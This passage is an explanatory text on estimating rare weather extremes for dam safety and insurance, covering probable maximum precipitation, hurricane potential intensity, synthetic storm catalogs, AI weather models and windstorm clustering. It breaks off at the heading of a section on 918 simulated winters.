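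PMP estimates are generally most sensitive to where meteorologists decide a storm could have occurred. Federal meteorologists assumed the Smethport storm could have occurred anywhere in a region about 1,000 miles long, from northern Alabama to central New York, but not east of the Appalachians. For rain lasting less than a day, estimates over much of the eastern United States depend strongly on whether a site lies inside that region. The restriction is plausible, but the Academies found no compelling scientific argument for placing the boundary where it is.

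The traditional method also doesn't account for climate change. Saturated air holds about 7% more water vapor for each degree Celsius of warming, so even a correct physical limit would rise over time.

### A maximum with a probability

The Academies recommended redefining probable maximum precipitation (PMP) as a depth with an "extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period. Australian guidelines have assigned probabilities to PMP estimates since 1987. For river basins in the western United States, estimates of the annual probability of PMP range from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million. At Whittier Narrows Dam in California alone, the uncertainty spans nearly three orders of magnitude around a mean of about one in 21,000.

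The review left the choice of probability to government agencies and dam-safety officials. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, those whose failure would probably kill people. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any year, between one and two would fail every year on average, which the Academies thought the public would probably not accept.

The main defense of the old standard is its safety record. The National Academies call it successful because few structures have failed from floods larger than those they were designed for. In *Expert Panel Recommends Major Update for Key Rainfall Metric* (Leslie, 2024), James Smith, who chaired the review, calls the assumption that rainfall has a limit "the original sin". He also considers it a brilliant piece of engineering because it led to very safe designs.

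This record helps in estimating probabilities because it covers so many dams. At a yearly failure rate of one in 10,000 per dam, today's dams would be expected to have more than 60 such failures in 40 years, and at one in a million, fewer than one. The scarcity of failures therefore suggests that floods beyond the design level are very rare, or that dams can survive more than their design flood. It does not show that a limit exists, because a possible but sufficiently rare flood would leave the same record.

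### Progress since the review

Researchers are trying to make the method less subjective. *On Using Medium-Range Ensemble Forecasts for Storm Transposition of Synoptic-Scale Systems* (Mure-Ravaud, 2026) uses archived weather forecasts to decide where a storm could have gone. It examines a series of atmospheric rivers (narrow bands of very moist air) that reached the US West Coast in October 2021. The European forecasting center had issued 51 slightly different forecasts at each of 43 start times, which gave 2,193 versions of the weather.

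Some versions brought heavy rain to two river basins far north of the area that was actually hit hardest, one in Oregon and the other in British Columbia. Mure-Ravaud took the wettest version for each basin, simulated it in finer detail and shifted the starting conditions slightly to increase the rainfall, which produced basin averages of 119 mm and 98 mm in 24 hours. This method replaces part of the analyst's judgment with physics, since a storm that no forecast brings to a basin probably should not be moved there. The paper quotes the Academies' new definition, which requires a probability, but the wettest version has no known return period because all 2,193 versions start from the weather of the same few weeks.

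US laws passed in 2021 and 2022 directed the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to update the national estimates of probable maximum precipitation. NOAA's *Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation Modernization* lists June 2030 as the date for the first new estimates, if the project is fully funded. The agency has also built a public library of extreme storms. The library had ten cases when NOAA's *Learning from the past* announced it, and now has 40, dating from 1996 to 2024. A support team funded by the 2021 law left the project at the end of the 2026 fiscal year.

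The Academies want future estimates to come from very long simulations by climate models detailed enough to represent individual storms. Smith expects the 2030 figures to rely on improved versions of the old method instead, because such simulations need too much computing time. NOAA's project page still defines PMP as the greatest depth "meteorologically possible". Kinder and Margo (2025), in *Probable Maximums Should Probably Have Rare Probabilities*, expect the new definition to significantly affect dam-safety decisions, and they say that extrapolating credibly to such rare probabilities is technically challenging.

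### Potential intensity

Hurricane wind has a better theoretical ceiling than rainfall. Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the theory of potential intensity in the 1980s by treating a hurricane as a heat engine. The storm takes up heat from the warm sea, mostly through evaporation, and releases it high in the atmosphere, where the air is very cold. Friction with the sea surface increases steeply with wind speed. At the potential intensity, friction uses up energy as fast as the heat engine can supply it. One common form of the result is

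V² = (C_k/C_D) × [(T_s − T_o)/T_o] × (k_s − k_a)

where:

- V is the maximum sustained wind speed.
- T_s is the temperature of the sea surface, and T_o is that of the air flowing out at the top of the storm, both in kelvins.
- k_s − k_a is the difference in heat content, including the heat stored in water vapor, between saturated air at the sea surface and the air just above it.
- C_k/C_D compares how readily the sea surface transfers heat to the air with how strongly it slows the wind.

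The upper limit on wind speed is about 86 meters per second (190 mph) for a sea surface at 29 °C (302 K), outflow at −73 °C (200 K), a heat difference of 16,000 joules per kilogram and a C_k/C_D ratio of 0.9. Outflow 10 °C warmer lowers the limit to about 180 mph. Reducing the ratio to 0.7 instead lowers it to about 170 mph, and this ratio is hard to measure in hurricane winds.

Most storms stay well below their maximum possible intensity. DeMaria and Kaplan (1994), in *Sea Surface Temperature and the Maximum Intensity of Atlantic Tropical Cyclones*, compared storms from 1962 to 1992 with an empirical maximum intensity for the sea surface temperature beneath them. The average storm reached about 55% of that maximum, and only about 20% reached 80% or more. Dry air, winds that change with height and cold water stirred up from below all weaken hurricanes, and many reach land before they fully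 strengthen.

Hurricanes can also exceed this ceiling. In 2006, Montgomery, Bell and colleagues concluded from aircraft measurements that Hurricane Isabel had exceeded its potential intensity in 2003. The theory describes a steady, symmetrical storm, and real hurricanes can be unsteady or asymmetrical.

Potential intensity is more useful when combined with data on how close storms come to it. Emanuel reported in 2000 that, among hurricanes whose strengthening was not cut short by land or cooler water, peak winds were about equally likely to fall anywhere between hurricane force (74 mph) and the potential intensity. If the potential intensity is 190 mph, about one such hurricane in twelve would peak above 180 mph. This calculation takes the upper limit from theory and the probability from the record of past storms.

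### The effect of a ceiling on the 250-year level

A ceiling lets an insurer reject a model that contains impossible events. How much it changes the 250-year level depends on how much of the tail lies above it. The table returns to the rainfall example and supposes that physics rules out more than 600 mm in a day. It removes the part of each curve above 600 mm and rescales the rest:

| Shape parameter | 250-year level without a ceiling | 250-year level with a 600 mm ceiling |
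|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 227 mm | 227 mm |
| 0 | 266 mm | 266 mm |
| 0.1 | 321 mm | 320 mm |
| 0.3 | 524 mm | 452 mm |

The ceiling on rainfall matters only for the heaviest tail, and the highest estimate is still twice the lowest. The ceiling has a larger effect at longer return periods. For a shape parameter of 0.3, it lowers the 1,000-year rainfall level from 794 mm to 543 mm.

A modeler could instead force the fitted curve to end at exactly 600 mm. With the same location and scale, that fixes the shape at −0.06 and gives a 250-year level of 241 mm. This estimate looks precise because the modeler has assumed that one simple curve describes the whole tail up to the limit, but a 250-year level of 452 mm is equally compatible with the same ceiling.

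A physical ceiling on wind speed still allows most damaging winds. Dixon found that most of the tail loss in a Florida portfolio came from winds above 120 mph, and a ceiling of 190 mph allows winds far above that. Potential intensity also does not limit how wide a storm is or which city it hits. The sum of an insurer's policy limits already caps its losses, but that cap does not determine its 250-year loss. If the limits total $10 billion, the 250-year loss could be $500 million or $5 billion.

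## Simulated storms and long synthetic catalogs

A ceiling on wind speed gives no probabilities for the storms below it, and about 40 years of reliable satellite data contain few strong storms on any one coast. Modelers therefore simulate storms that have not happened. They can recombine the statistics of past storms, use physical equations to simulate how weak disturbances grow in a modeled climate, or treat each run of a weather-forecasting model as a season that could have occurred. Methods like these produce the synthetic event sets in catastrophe models. They differ in how much they rely on the short record or on physics to estimate the tail.

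### Recombining past storms

STORM is a public model of tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). In *Generation of a global synthetic tropical cyclone hazard dataset using STORM*, Bloemendaal, Haigh and colleagues (2020) fitted it to 38 years of storm tracks from around the world, beginning in 1980.

For each simulated year, STORM draws the number of new storms in each ocean basin from a Poisson distribution. The average is 10.8 in the North Atlantic, 22.5 in the western Pacific and 2.0 in the northern Indian Ocean. Each storm gets a random starting month and place, with probabilities based on when and where past storms formed.

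The storm then moves in three-hour steps. Its changes in longitude (Δx) and latitude (Δy) depend on the previous step:

Δx_t = a₀ + a₁Δx_(t−1) + noise

Δy_t = b₀ + b₁Δy_(t−1) + b₂/y + noise

Here y is the current latitude, and the noise has the same spread as the formula's errors on real storms. The coefficients vary by basin and by five-degree latitude band.

Central pressure changes in a similar way:

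ΔP_t = c₀ + c₁ΔP_(t−1) + c₂e^(−c₃X) + noise

X is the gap between the storm's pressure and the lowest pressure the sea temperature can support. As the gap closes, the term with c₂ grows and raises the pressure, so storms near their limit tend to weaken. STORM estimates this limit mainly from the deepest storms recorded at each sea temperature, so the limit depends largely on the same 38 years of data. STORM also keeps each pressure change between the 1st and 99th percentiles of observed changes, which rules out the fastest strengthening. A fitted curve converts pressure into wind speed.

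Once the storm's center has been over land for nine hours, a decay formula takes over:

V = 26.7 + (0.9V₀ − 26.7)e^(−0.095t) − C

V₀ is the wind speed at landfall in knots, t is the number of hours since landfall, and C is a correction for distance from the landfall point. After 12 hours, at 100 km from that point, C is close to zero and a 120-knot hurricane has weakened to about 53 knots. The formula is based on US landfalls and may be less accurate elsewhere.

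Bloemendaal and colleagues used STORM to simulate 10,000 years of storms. At the model's average rates, this produces about 714,000 storms from about 2,700 in the input data. Many stretches of coast had no landfall in the 38-year record, but every coast in a cyclone region has several in the simulation. This is a form of pooling, because STORM assumes that storms in the same basin and latitude band move alike. A storm that missed one town therefore provides evidence about the next town along the coast.

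### Return periods from 10,000 years

With a catalog this long, an analyst can rank the simulated winds and read off a 250-year level without fitting a curve. Bloemendaal, de Moel and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of global tropical cyclone wind speed probabilities using the STORM dataset*, did this for storms passing within 100 km of various cities:

| City | Category 3 or stronger | Category 4 or stronger | Category 5 |
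|---|---|---|---|
| San Juan | 12 years | 22 years | 131 years |
| Miami | 28 years | 48 years | 155 years |
| Houston | 92 years | 205 years | 1,230 years |
| Mumbai | 199 years | 285 years | 2,403 years |

A 10,000-year synthetic catalog contains only about eight Category 5 storms near Houston, so simulation noise alone gives the estimate of their frequency a standard error of about 35%.

They also tested the usual alternative, fitting an extreme value distribution to a short record. They drew 1,000 random 38-year samples from the catalog, fitted five kinds of distribution to each, and compared the results with the full 10,000 years. Four of the five gave substantially higher winds than the catalog, particularly at return periods beyond 100 years. The Pareto distribution came closest to the catalog, and the generalized extreme value distribution had the largest error, overestimating the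 1,000-year wind speed in the North Atlantic by 117 meters per second (m/s).

The fitted curves exaggerated the tail because simulated winds level off near the ceiling, and a 38-year sample contains too few strong storms to show this. But the comparison treats STORM as the truth, and STORM has a ceiling by design, so the result applies to real storms if their winds level off as STORM's do. In the eastern Pacific and the Southern Hemisphere, STORM's winds stayed below the highest observed winds, so its own tail may be too light there.

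### Errors that more simulated years cannot remove

Simulating 1,000 years with STORM takes a few hours, so a longer catalog requires little extra computing time. The extra years reduce the noise at each location but leave the fitted coefficients unchanged. In the northern Indian Ocean, the input contains about 76 storms, which gives the estimated average number of storms per year a standard error of 11%. The 10,000-year catalog has about 20,000 storms there, which reduces the simulation noise in that average to 0.7% but does not reduce the 11% error from the input.

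The problem is worse for strong storms. In STORM, a Category 5 storm forms in the North Atlantic about once every six years. At that rate, 38 years would contain about six, and a rate estimated from six storms has a standard error of about 40%. STORM can estimate the rate better than a simple count can because its pressure formula uses data from storms of every strength. But if the formula is wrong for the strongest storms, six examples may be too few to reveal the error.

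Bloemendaal and colleagues also warn that 38 years may overrepresent one phase of slow climate cycles.

Some errors come from the model's structure. STORM simulates each basin separately and deletes storms at the boundaries. Darwin, in northern Australia, is near such a boundary, and STORM's wind speed there is 18 m/s lower than another model's. The difference was under 5 m/s in 13 of 18 such comparisons. Return periods can differ much more than wind speeds. Another team estimated a return period of about 500 years for a Category 3 storm within 150 km of Mumbai, compared with 138 years in STORM.

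### Storms grown from random seeds

Kerry Emanuel and colleagues published a method in 2006 and 2008 that relies less on past storms. It starts with the winds, temperatures and humidity of a climate, taken from weather records or a climate model. The program places weak disturbances, called seeds, at random over the oceans and through the year. Most die out because the air is too dry, the sea is too cool or the wind changes too much with height. The rest make up the event set. The modeler then scales their number to match the observed number of storms per year, which determines how many years the set represents.

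Large-scale winds carry each seed, with a small drift caused by the Earth's rotation. Monthly average winds alone would send storms from the same place along nearly the same path, so the program adds random fluctuations to the winds that resemble real day-to-day changes. *PepC-Global* (2026) questions whether these artificial winds are consistent with the temperatures and humidity used elsewhere in the model. It also notes that modelers set the steering coefficients somewhat subjectively instead of fitting them to data.

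A physical model then calculates the storm's strength. Emanuel's original version simulates a symmetrical vortex above an ocean that cools as the wind stirs up deeper water. A faster version from 2017, called FAST, reduces the problem to two equations. Without the ocean cooling, they are

dV/dt = (C_k/2h) × [(1 − γ)V_p²m³ − (1 − γm³)V²]

dm/dt = (C_k/2h) × [(1 − m)V − χSm]

where:

- V is the storm's wind speed and V_p is the potential intensity.
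- m is the moisture in the storm's core, from 0 for dry to 1 for saturated.
- S is the wind shear, the change in wind with height, and χ measures how dry the surrounding air is.
- C_k describes how readily heat passes from sea to air, h is the depth of the air layer near the surface, and γ is a constant of roughly 0.4.

In the first equation, heat gained from the sea strengthens the wind and friction weakens it. In the second, stronger wind moistens the core, while shear mixes in dry air. The wind settles at the potential intensity if the core is saturated, and at 62% of it if shear holds the core moisture m at 0.8.

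These equations add information because they link a storm's strength to conditions that meteorologists measure daily worldwide. A modeler can estimate how strong storms could become off a coast with no recorded landfall, or in a warmer climate. The results can differ greatly from those of a fitted curve. Emanuel's method produced the simulated storms behind the Bald Point surge estimates, in which a 5-meter surge had a return period of 40 years instead of 400.

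The physics is still approximate. *Learning a Stochastic Differential Equation Model of Tropical Cyclone Intensification* (2026) compared a simulation based on FAST with a model that learned from past data how storms strengthen. On a measure based on the cube of wind speed, FAST somewhat underestimated intensity and the learned model somewhat overestimated it. Storm paths may explain part of the difference, because the FAST simulation generated its own tracks while the learned model followed real ones.

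### Alternative climates for the same 44 years

In *Reask UTC*, Loridan and Bruneau (2025) measured part of the uncertainty that a long catalog does not show. Their Unified Tropical Cyclone model (UTC) uses machine learning to predict each storm's hourly movement and change in pressure from sea temperature, wind shear and steering winds. They trained it on storms from 1980 to 2020. The number of storms in a simulated year depends on climate patterns such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific.

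They first simulated each year from 1980 to 2023 2,500 times in its actual climate, which produced 110,000 years of storms. To check how stable the results were, they divided the simulated years into ten sets of 11,000. The return period of Category 5 winds on a stretch of the Louisiana coast was 40 to 45 years in all ten sets, so the estimate appeared to have converged.

They then replaced the actual climate with 50 alternative versions of the same period from a climate model, after correcting the model's average to match observations. Each version has a different sequence of warm and cool years that could have occurred.

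| Coast | Return period of Category 5 winds, actual climate | Return period, 50 alternative climates |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 40–45 years | 40–80 years |
| The Carolinas | 160–180 years | 100–300 years |

Simulation noise explains little of the wider range for Louisiana, because a 50-year return period estimated from 11,000 simulated years has a standard error of about 7%. The actual climate is at the high-risk end of Louisiana's range, which suggests that the past four decades were unlucky there. If so, a catalog based only on those decades would overstate the long-run risk.

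Even the wider ranges leave out some uncertainty, because all 50 climates come from one climate model and the storms in each follow the same learned relationships. If UTC's relationship between very warm water and hurricane strengthening, learned from 40 years of data, is wrong, the error affects the storms in all 50 climates.

### Forecast runs as alternative seasons

Weather services run each long-range forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions, and after about two weeks the runs contain different weather. The services also test their current models by rerunning them for past years, which leaves a large archive of simulated seasons. The UNSEEN method (UNprecedented Simulated Extremes using ENsembles) pools these runs. If 40 runs simulate January 2010, each counts as a January that could have happened in that year's climate.

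In *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017) used climate simulations to study the storms of early 2014. Southeast England had 30% more rain that January than in any previous January in over a century, and flooding that winter led to 18,700 insurance claims. The researchers collected 22,400 simulated months from October to March, equivalent to about 3,700 winters, from a Met Office model run for the years 1980–2015.

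In any given winter, southeast England had a 7% chance that at least one month would break its rainfall record. Across four regions of England, the chance of at least one record was 34%. The 205 mm that fell in January 2014 had a yearly probability of just over 1%, so planners could have anticipated such a month.

The larger sample also narrowed the range of plausible extremes. When Thompson and colleagues used only 35 simulated years at a time, the upper end of the range for the 100-year monthly rainfall was 234 mm. With the full set, they estimated the 100-year level at 205 to 210 mm and the yearly probability of 234 mm at 0.05%. About 15 of the 3,700 winters should exceed the 250-year level, enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 26% if the model is right.

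Kelder, Marjoribanks and colleagues, in *An open workflow to gain insights about low-likelihood high-impact weather events*, set out three tests that the pooled runs should pass:

- **Independence.** The runs must contain different weather. If they resemble each other, 10,000 simulated years may hold far less information than the number suggests.
- **Stability.** The model must not drift toward a different climate as a run continues, or the later months will not be comparable with the earlier ones.
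- **Realism.** Simulated events must resemble observed ones.

To test whether their simulations were realistic, Thompson and colleagues drew 1,000 artificial records of the same length as the observations for each of 16 forecast months. They calculated the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of each record. All four observed values fell within the middle 95% of the simulated ones. The team cautions that results from a single model may still be overconfident.

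### Three tests on Norwegian rainfall

*Using UNSEEN trends to detect decadal changes in 100-year precipitation extremes* (Kelder, Müller and colleagues, 2020) applied all three tests to the heaviest three-day autumn rainfall in western Norway. The simulations came from SEAS5, the seasonal forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplied 25 runs from each of four starting months in each of 35 years, or 3,500 simulated autumns.

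Across all 300 pairs of runs for each starting month, the typical correlation was close to zero, as expected if the runs were independent. Rainfall extremes were similar whichever month the forecast started in, so the model was stable.

The simulated rainfall failed the realism test because its extremes were much too small. The researchers had left out rain from convective storms, which a model with 36 km grid cells cannot represent directly. They multiplied all the simulated totals by 1.74 to match the observed average, and the corrected data passed.

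Damaging floods struck the region in 2005 and 2014. A curve fitted to the 35-year record estimated a return period of 60 years for the rainfall that caused each flood, with a 95% interval from 18 years to infinity. The corrected simulations gave 21 years, with an interval of 19 to 24, which is consistent with two such events in 35 years. The largest simulated event had 1.5 times the rainfall of the largest observed event and a return period of about 2,000 years.

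The interval of 19 to 24 years is too narrow because it omits the uncertainty in the 1.74 correction. If the standard deviation of the yearly maximum is a quarter of its average, an average of 35 observed values has a standard error of about 4%. Scaling the simulations up or down by that amount would change a 21-year return period to about 16 or 29 years. Kelder and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals do not measure physical credibility, since the uncorrected simulations had produced equally precise but wrong estimates.

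The realism test is also weak in the tail. Thirty-five observations were too few to establish whether the shape parameter was positive, zero or negative, so a model whose shape was wrong by 0.1 would often pass the test. In the earlier rainfall example, changing the shape from 0 to 0.1 raises the 250-year level by about a fifth.

Pooling runs can also reveal changes in the climate that a short record would miss. On Svalbard, in the Arctic, for example, rainfall that had a 100-year return period in 1981 had a 41-year return period by 2015.

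### European windstorms and coarse grids

Catastrophe modelers have used the same kind of archive for wind. CoreLogic's *SEAS5 Counterfactual Analysis* describes storm footprints that the University of Birmingham extracted from SEAS5. Each footprint maps the area and strength of a storm's winds. The set covers the winters of 1981 to 2016 with 51 runs each, or 1,836 simulated seasons. About seven seasons should exceed the 250-year level, so that level has a standard error of nearly 40% before counting any error in the model.

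CoreLogic used the set to argue that western Europe's recent low storm losses reflect natural variability rather than a lasting fall in risk. The simulated rate of 10-year storms dropped around 2008 and rose again by 2016. CoreLogic makes the same argument for 60-year storms, but the evidence is weaker because each five-year average uses 255 simulated seasons, which should contain only about four such storms. The analysis compares storm severity, not insured losses. CoreLogic sells a European windstorm model.

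Forecast archives suit winter storms better than hurricanes. A European windstorm can be over 1,000 km wide, so a model with 36 km grid cells can represent its main features. The strongest winds in an intense hurricane may lie within 20 or 30 km of its center. A model this coarse smooths them out, so its most intense hurricanes are too weak even when their tracks are realistic. Emanuel's method avoids this problem by taking only the surrounding climate from the coarse model and calculating the storm's strength separately.

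### Event sets from AI weather models

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere, and can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based models. This makes very long simulations affordable. Gao (2026), in *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence*, used NVIDIA's FourCastNet to make a ten-day forecast of global weather, then started the next forecast from the last day of the previous one. Repeating this 1,825 times produced 50 years of weather in 65 hours, for about $130 in computing costs.

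A detection program found 2,157 simulated cyclones around North America. They rotated in the right direction and had plausible sizes, but they were too weak. Gao estimates that simulating 10,000 years would cost about $26,000 on the same chip or under $5,000 on newer ones. Both estimates assume that cost is proportional to the number of years, and they exclude storage, correction and validation.

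Gao suggests correcting the storms' intensity with extreme value distributions and historical data. The AI model would then supply the tracks and the connections between regions, but the tail would again depend on extrapolating from a short record.

Part of the weakness comes from the training data. Many AI models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather since 1940 that combines observations with a physics-based model. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of tropical cyclones, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would underestimate them too.

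### Extremes beyond the training data

An event set for estimating the 250-year loss must include storms stronger than most or all of those in a 40-year record. In early 2025, Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues wrote in *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* that it was unclear how well AI models could extrapolate to such events.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether the AI weather model FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For a second, they removed every sample with a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 or above, about a quarter of the total. For a third, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They then used each version to forecast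 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The two versions trained on strong storms forecast the 20 storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their intensity. The version trained without strong storms predicted the tracks about as well, but its storms stopped strengthening soon after they passed the intensity limit of the training data. When a forecast began with a storm already beyond that limit, the model weakened it. Removing data at random had done little harm, so the smaller amount of data does not explain the failure.

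FourCastNet could partly transfer what it learned about strong storms from one ocean to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the model still produced intense storms in that region, though less reliably than when trained on the full data. An AI event set might therefore include a storm that is unprecedented on one coast if similar storms have occurred elsewhere, but a storm stronger than any in the training data would be harder to generate.

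Other AI models have shown a similar limit. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of local heat, cold and wind records in 2018 and 2020. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi underestimated both the number of records and their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The European center's physics-based model forecast records better at nearly all forecast lengths, although most of the AI models were more accurate in ordinary weather.

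Those AI models give a single forecast, which tends to smooth out extremes. Newer ones produce many possible forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), a study from the insurer AXA and the French research institute INRIA, tested such models on 178 tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind's FGN predicted storm locations better than the European center's physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025. It also placed the areas of strong wind more accurately. But FGN and an earlier Google DeepMind model, GenCast, underestimated peak winds, even after further training on more detailed data. Chalumeau and colleagues did not withhold strong storms from training, so their results do not show whether the newer models can predict storms more intense than those in their training data.

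Modelers can compensate for a short record by training AI on a physics-based simulation, which can contain stronger storms than the observations do. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) presents HiRO-ACEv2, which imitates a global model with 3 km grid cells. One network simulates the weather at 100 km resolution, and a second adds the fine detail. HiRO-ACEv2 can generate large sets of cyclones with less than a three-hundredth of the computation the original model needs. However, it also learns the original model's errors, and its rarest storms still depend on how many such storms the original simulation contained.

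Simulating an extreme storm is easier than estimating its probability. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used a weather model that can calculate how small changes in the starting conditions alter the outcome. The study adjusted the conditions before Hurricane Fiona (2022) so that the simulated storm turned toward the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. An insurer could use this storm as a stress test, but a search for the worst outcome does not show how often it would occur.

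Rare event sampling simulates more extremes while keeping track of their probabilities. A program starts many runs of a physics-based model, copies those that seem to be heading toward an extreme, and stops some of the others. If it makes ten copies of a run, each counts as a tenth of a run, so the final frequencies remain correct. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses an AI forecast to choose which runs to copy, and tests this on heat waves in a simplified climate model. The AI forecast saves computing time, but the physics-based model still determines how hot the heat waves become, so any error in its physics remains.

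## Clustering of events within a year

A synthetic event set gives each storm a yearly rate, but a year's total loss also depends on how many storms strike in the same year. *The role of serial European windstorm clustering for extreme seasonal losses* (Priestley, Dacre and colleagues, 2018) puts insured losses from European windstorms at €20 billion for the 1990 season and €16 billion for 1999. Daria, the best-known storm of the 1990 season, cost $5.1 billion, and Lothar, the best-known of the 1999 season, cost $6.2 billion. Most of the rest came from other storms, such as Herta, Vivian and Wiebke, which followed Daria within about five weeks.

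A series of storms can also cost an insurer more than one large storm with the same total loss. Suppose an insurer pays the first €100 million of each storm and its reinsurer pays the rest. The insurer pays €100 million if a single storm costs €400 million, but the full €400 million if four storms cost €100 million each.

### The negative binomial model

If storms follow a Poisson process, the yearly number of storms has a variance-to-mean ratio, D, of 1. Overdispersed counts have a D above 1, so very quiet and very busy years are both more common than in a Poisson process.

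Modelers often describe such counts with the negative binomial distribution. Khare, Bonazzi and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling clustering of natural hazard phenomena*, simulate it in two steps. Each year they multiply the average rate m by a random factor, which represents how stormy the year's weather is, and then draw a Poisson number of storms at the new rate. The factor comes from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance v. The long-run average stays at m, but the ratio rises to

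D = 1 + vm

and the probability of n storms in a year is

P(n) = [Γ(n + k)/(Γ(k) n!)] × (1/D)^k × (1 − 1/D)^n

where k = 1/v.

Suppose a country has two damaging storms a year on average. A ratio of 1.5 then means that v is 0.25 and k is 4:

| Storms in a year | Independent storms (ratio 1) | Clustered storms (ratio 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 19.8% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| 7 or more | 0.45% | 2.0% |
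| 9 or more | 0.02% | 0.39% |

Clustering shortens the return period of a year with six or more storms from 60 years to 24. A 1-in-250 year has about seven storms if they are independent and about nine if they cluster.

The effect on losses is usually smaller, because the cost of each storm varies too. If the cost of a storm has mean a and standard deviation s, and does not depend on the number of storms, the variance of the yearly total is m(s² + Da²). Raising D from 1 to 1.5 increases the standard deviation of the total by 22% if every storm costs the same, but by only 5% if s is twice a. When losses vary greatly from storm to storm, the yearly total depends more on the size of the largest storm than on the number of storms.

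Clustering hardly changes the 250-year loss from a single storm. It slightly lowers the chance that a year has at least one storm above a given size, because more of the storms fall in the same years, but the difference is negligible for very rare storms.

### Evidence from a few decades of winters

For independent storms, the standard error of a ratio estimated from n years is about √[2/(n − 1)]. With 30 winters this is 0.26, so a true ratio of 1.5 is less than two standard errors above 1 and would often go undetected. Halving the standard error would take about 117 winters.

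Khare and colleagues examined 135 of the most intense European windstorms from 1972 to 2010 and found a ratio of 1.39. They consider this strong evidence of clustering, but the ratio is only 1.7 standard errors above 1.

In *On the clustering of winter storm loss events over Germany* (2014), Karremann, Pinto and colleagues used data from weather stations and two reconstructions of past weather to estimate potential losses for 30 winters. They put the return period of a storm series like the one in 1990 at 40 to 65 years, depending on the distribution. Under a Poisson process, exactly four storms of a size expected once a year would occur in the same winter about once in 65 years. They found that the Poisson distribution clearly departed from the data for such rare series and that the negative binomial fitted better.

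Karremann and colleagues added 4,092 years of climate-model simulations to reduce the uncertainty. Raschke (2015) reanalyzed their counts in *Statistical detection and modeling of the over-dispersion of winter storm occurrence*, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The criterion favored the Poisson distribution in five of nine samples from the 30 real winters, but it favored clustering in all three samples from the simulated years.

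Raschke then took the strength of clustering from the simulations, v = 0.307, and applied it to the real winters, which left only the average rate to estimate. The clustered model now did better in seven of the nine samples. This is only limited support, because all nine samples describe the same 30 winters and several of the margins were tiny. With that value of v, four storms of the once-a-year size would strike in the same winter about once in 41 years, close to the lower end of Karremann and colleagues' range.

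### Longer records and more severe storms

The ratio D depends on which storms the analyst counts. If v is 0.25, D is 1.5 for storms that occur twice a year but only 1.05 for storms that occur once in five years, even though the same weather drives both. Raschke therefore recommends comparing v, which equals (D − 1)/m.

Cusack (2016), in *The observed clustering of damaging extratropical cyclones in Europe*, applied this measure to eight storm records, six of them more than a century long. In the shortest, which covers 42 years, severe storms appeared to cluster more strongly in France and central Europe than further north, but the difference mostly disappeared when Cusack removed the exceptional winter of 1989–90.

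The longer records, drawn from wind measurements, lists of storm deaths and descriptions of damage, all suggest that v increases with severity, at least up to storms with a return period of about 20 years. For British storms rarer than once in five years, v is about 1. If storms this severe were independent, three or more would strike in one winter about once in 870 years. With v equal to 1, this would happen about once in 216 years, so an insurer estimating its 250-year total would need to include such a winter.

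Changes in record-keeping can look like clustering. The Czech record, which begins in 1500, lists more severe storms in later centuries, probably because more documents survive. Periods with fuller records have higher counts, which raises the variance of the counts even if the storms are independent. Cusack shortened some records to limit this problem, but they still add less information than their length suggests.

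### The jet stream and pressure patterns

The way storms form and move provides physical evidence for clustering that does not depend on counting rare storms. Windstorms tend to reach western Europe in groups when the jet stream, a band of fast wind high in the atmosphere, is unusually strong and straight and extends toward the continent. Large atmospheric waves break along its sides and hold it in place. Waves that break to the south push the jet and its storms north, waves that break to the north push them south, and waves on both sides keep them in between. While the jet is held in place, successive storms follow similar paths. New storms can also form along the cold front trailing an earlier one.

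Modelers can use this connection to estimate clustering indirectly. They first relate the number of storms in each winter to indices of large-scale pressure patterns:

ln(expected storms) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

Here each z is the winter average of one index, and the coefficients b come from a Poisson regression. The fitted equation gives an expected number for each winter, which is high in some winters and low in others. If storms are independent once the pattern is known, then

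D = 1 + (variance of the expected number)/(mean of the expected number).

This approach uses the weather of every winter, including those without a severe storm. Pressure readings also go back further than reliable records of storm damage, so a modeler can sample more combinations of patterns.

Hunter, Stephenson and colleagues (2015), in *New perspectives on the collective risk of extratropical cyclones*, fitted such a regression to 53 winters of storms near Gothenburg, Sweden. Only the Scandinavian pattern, an index of whether pressure over Scandinavia is high or low, had a statistically significant effect. A one-unit fall in the index, toward lower pressure, raised the expected number of storms by about 21%. The remaining variation did not depart significantly from a Poisson process. Walz, Befort and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling serial clustering and inter‐annual variability of European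 winter windstorms*, also model clustering from large-scale drivers.

The regression will underestimate clustering if the chosen indices omit a factor that makes storms bunch. Hunter and colleagues also counted storms of all strengths, and their coefficients may not apply to the few that cause large losses.

### Seasonal losses in 918 simulated winters

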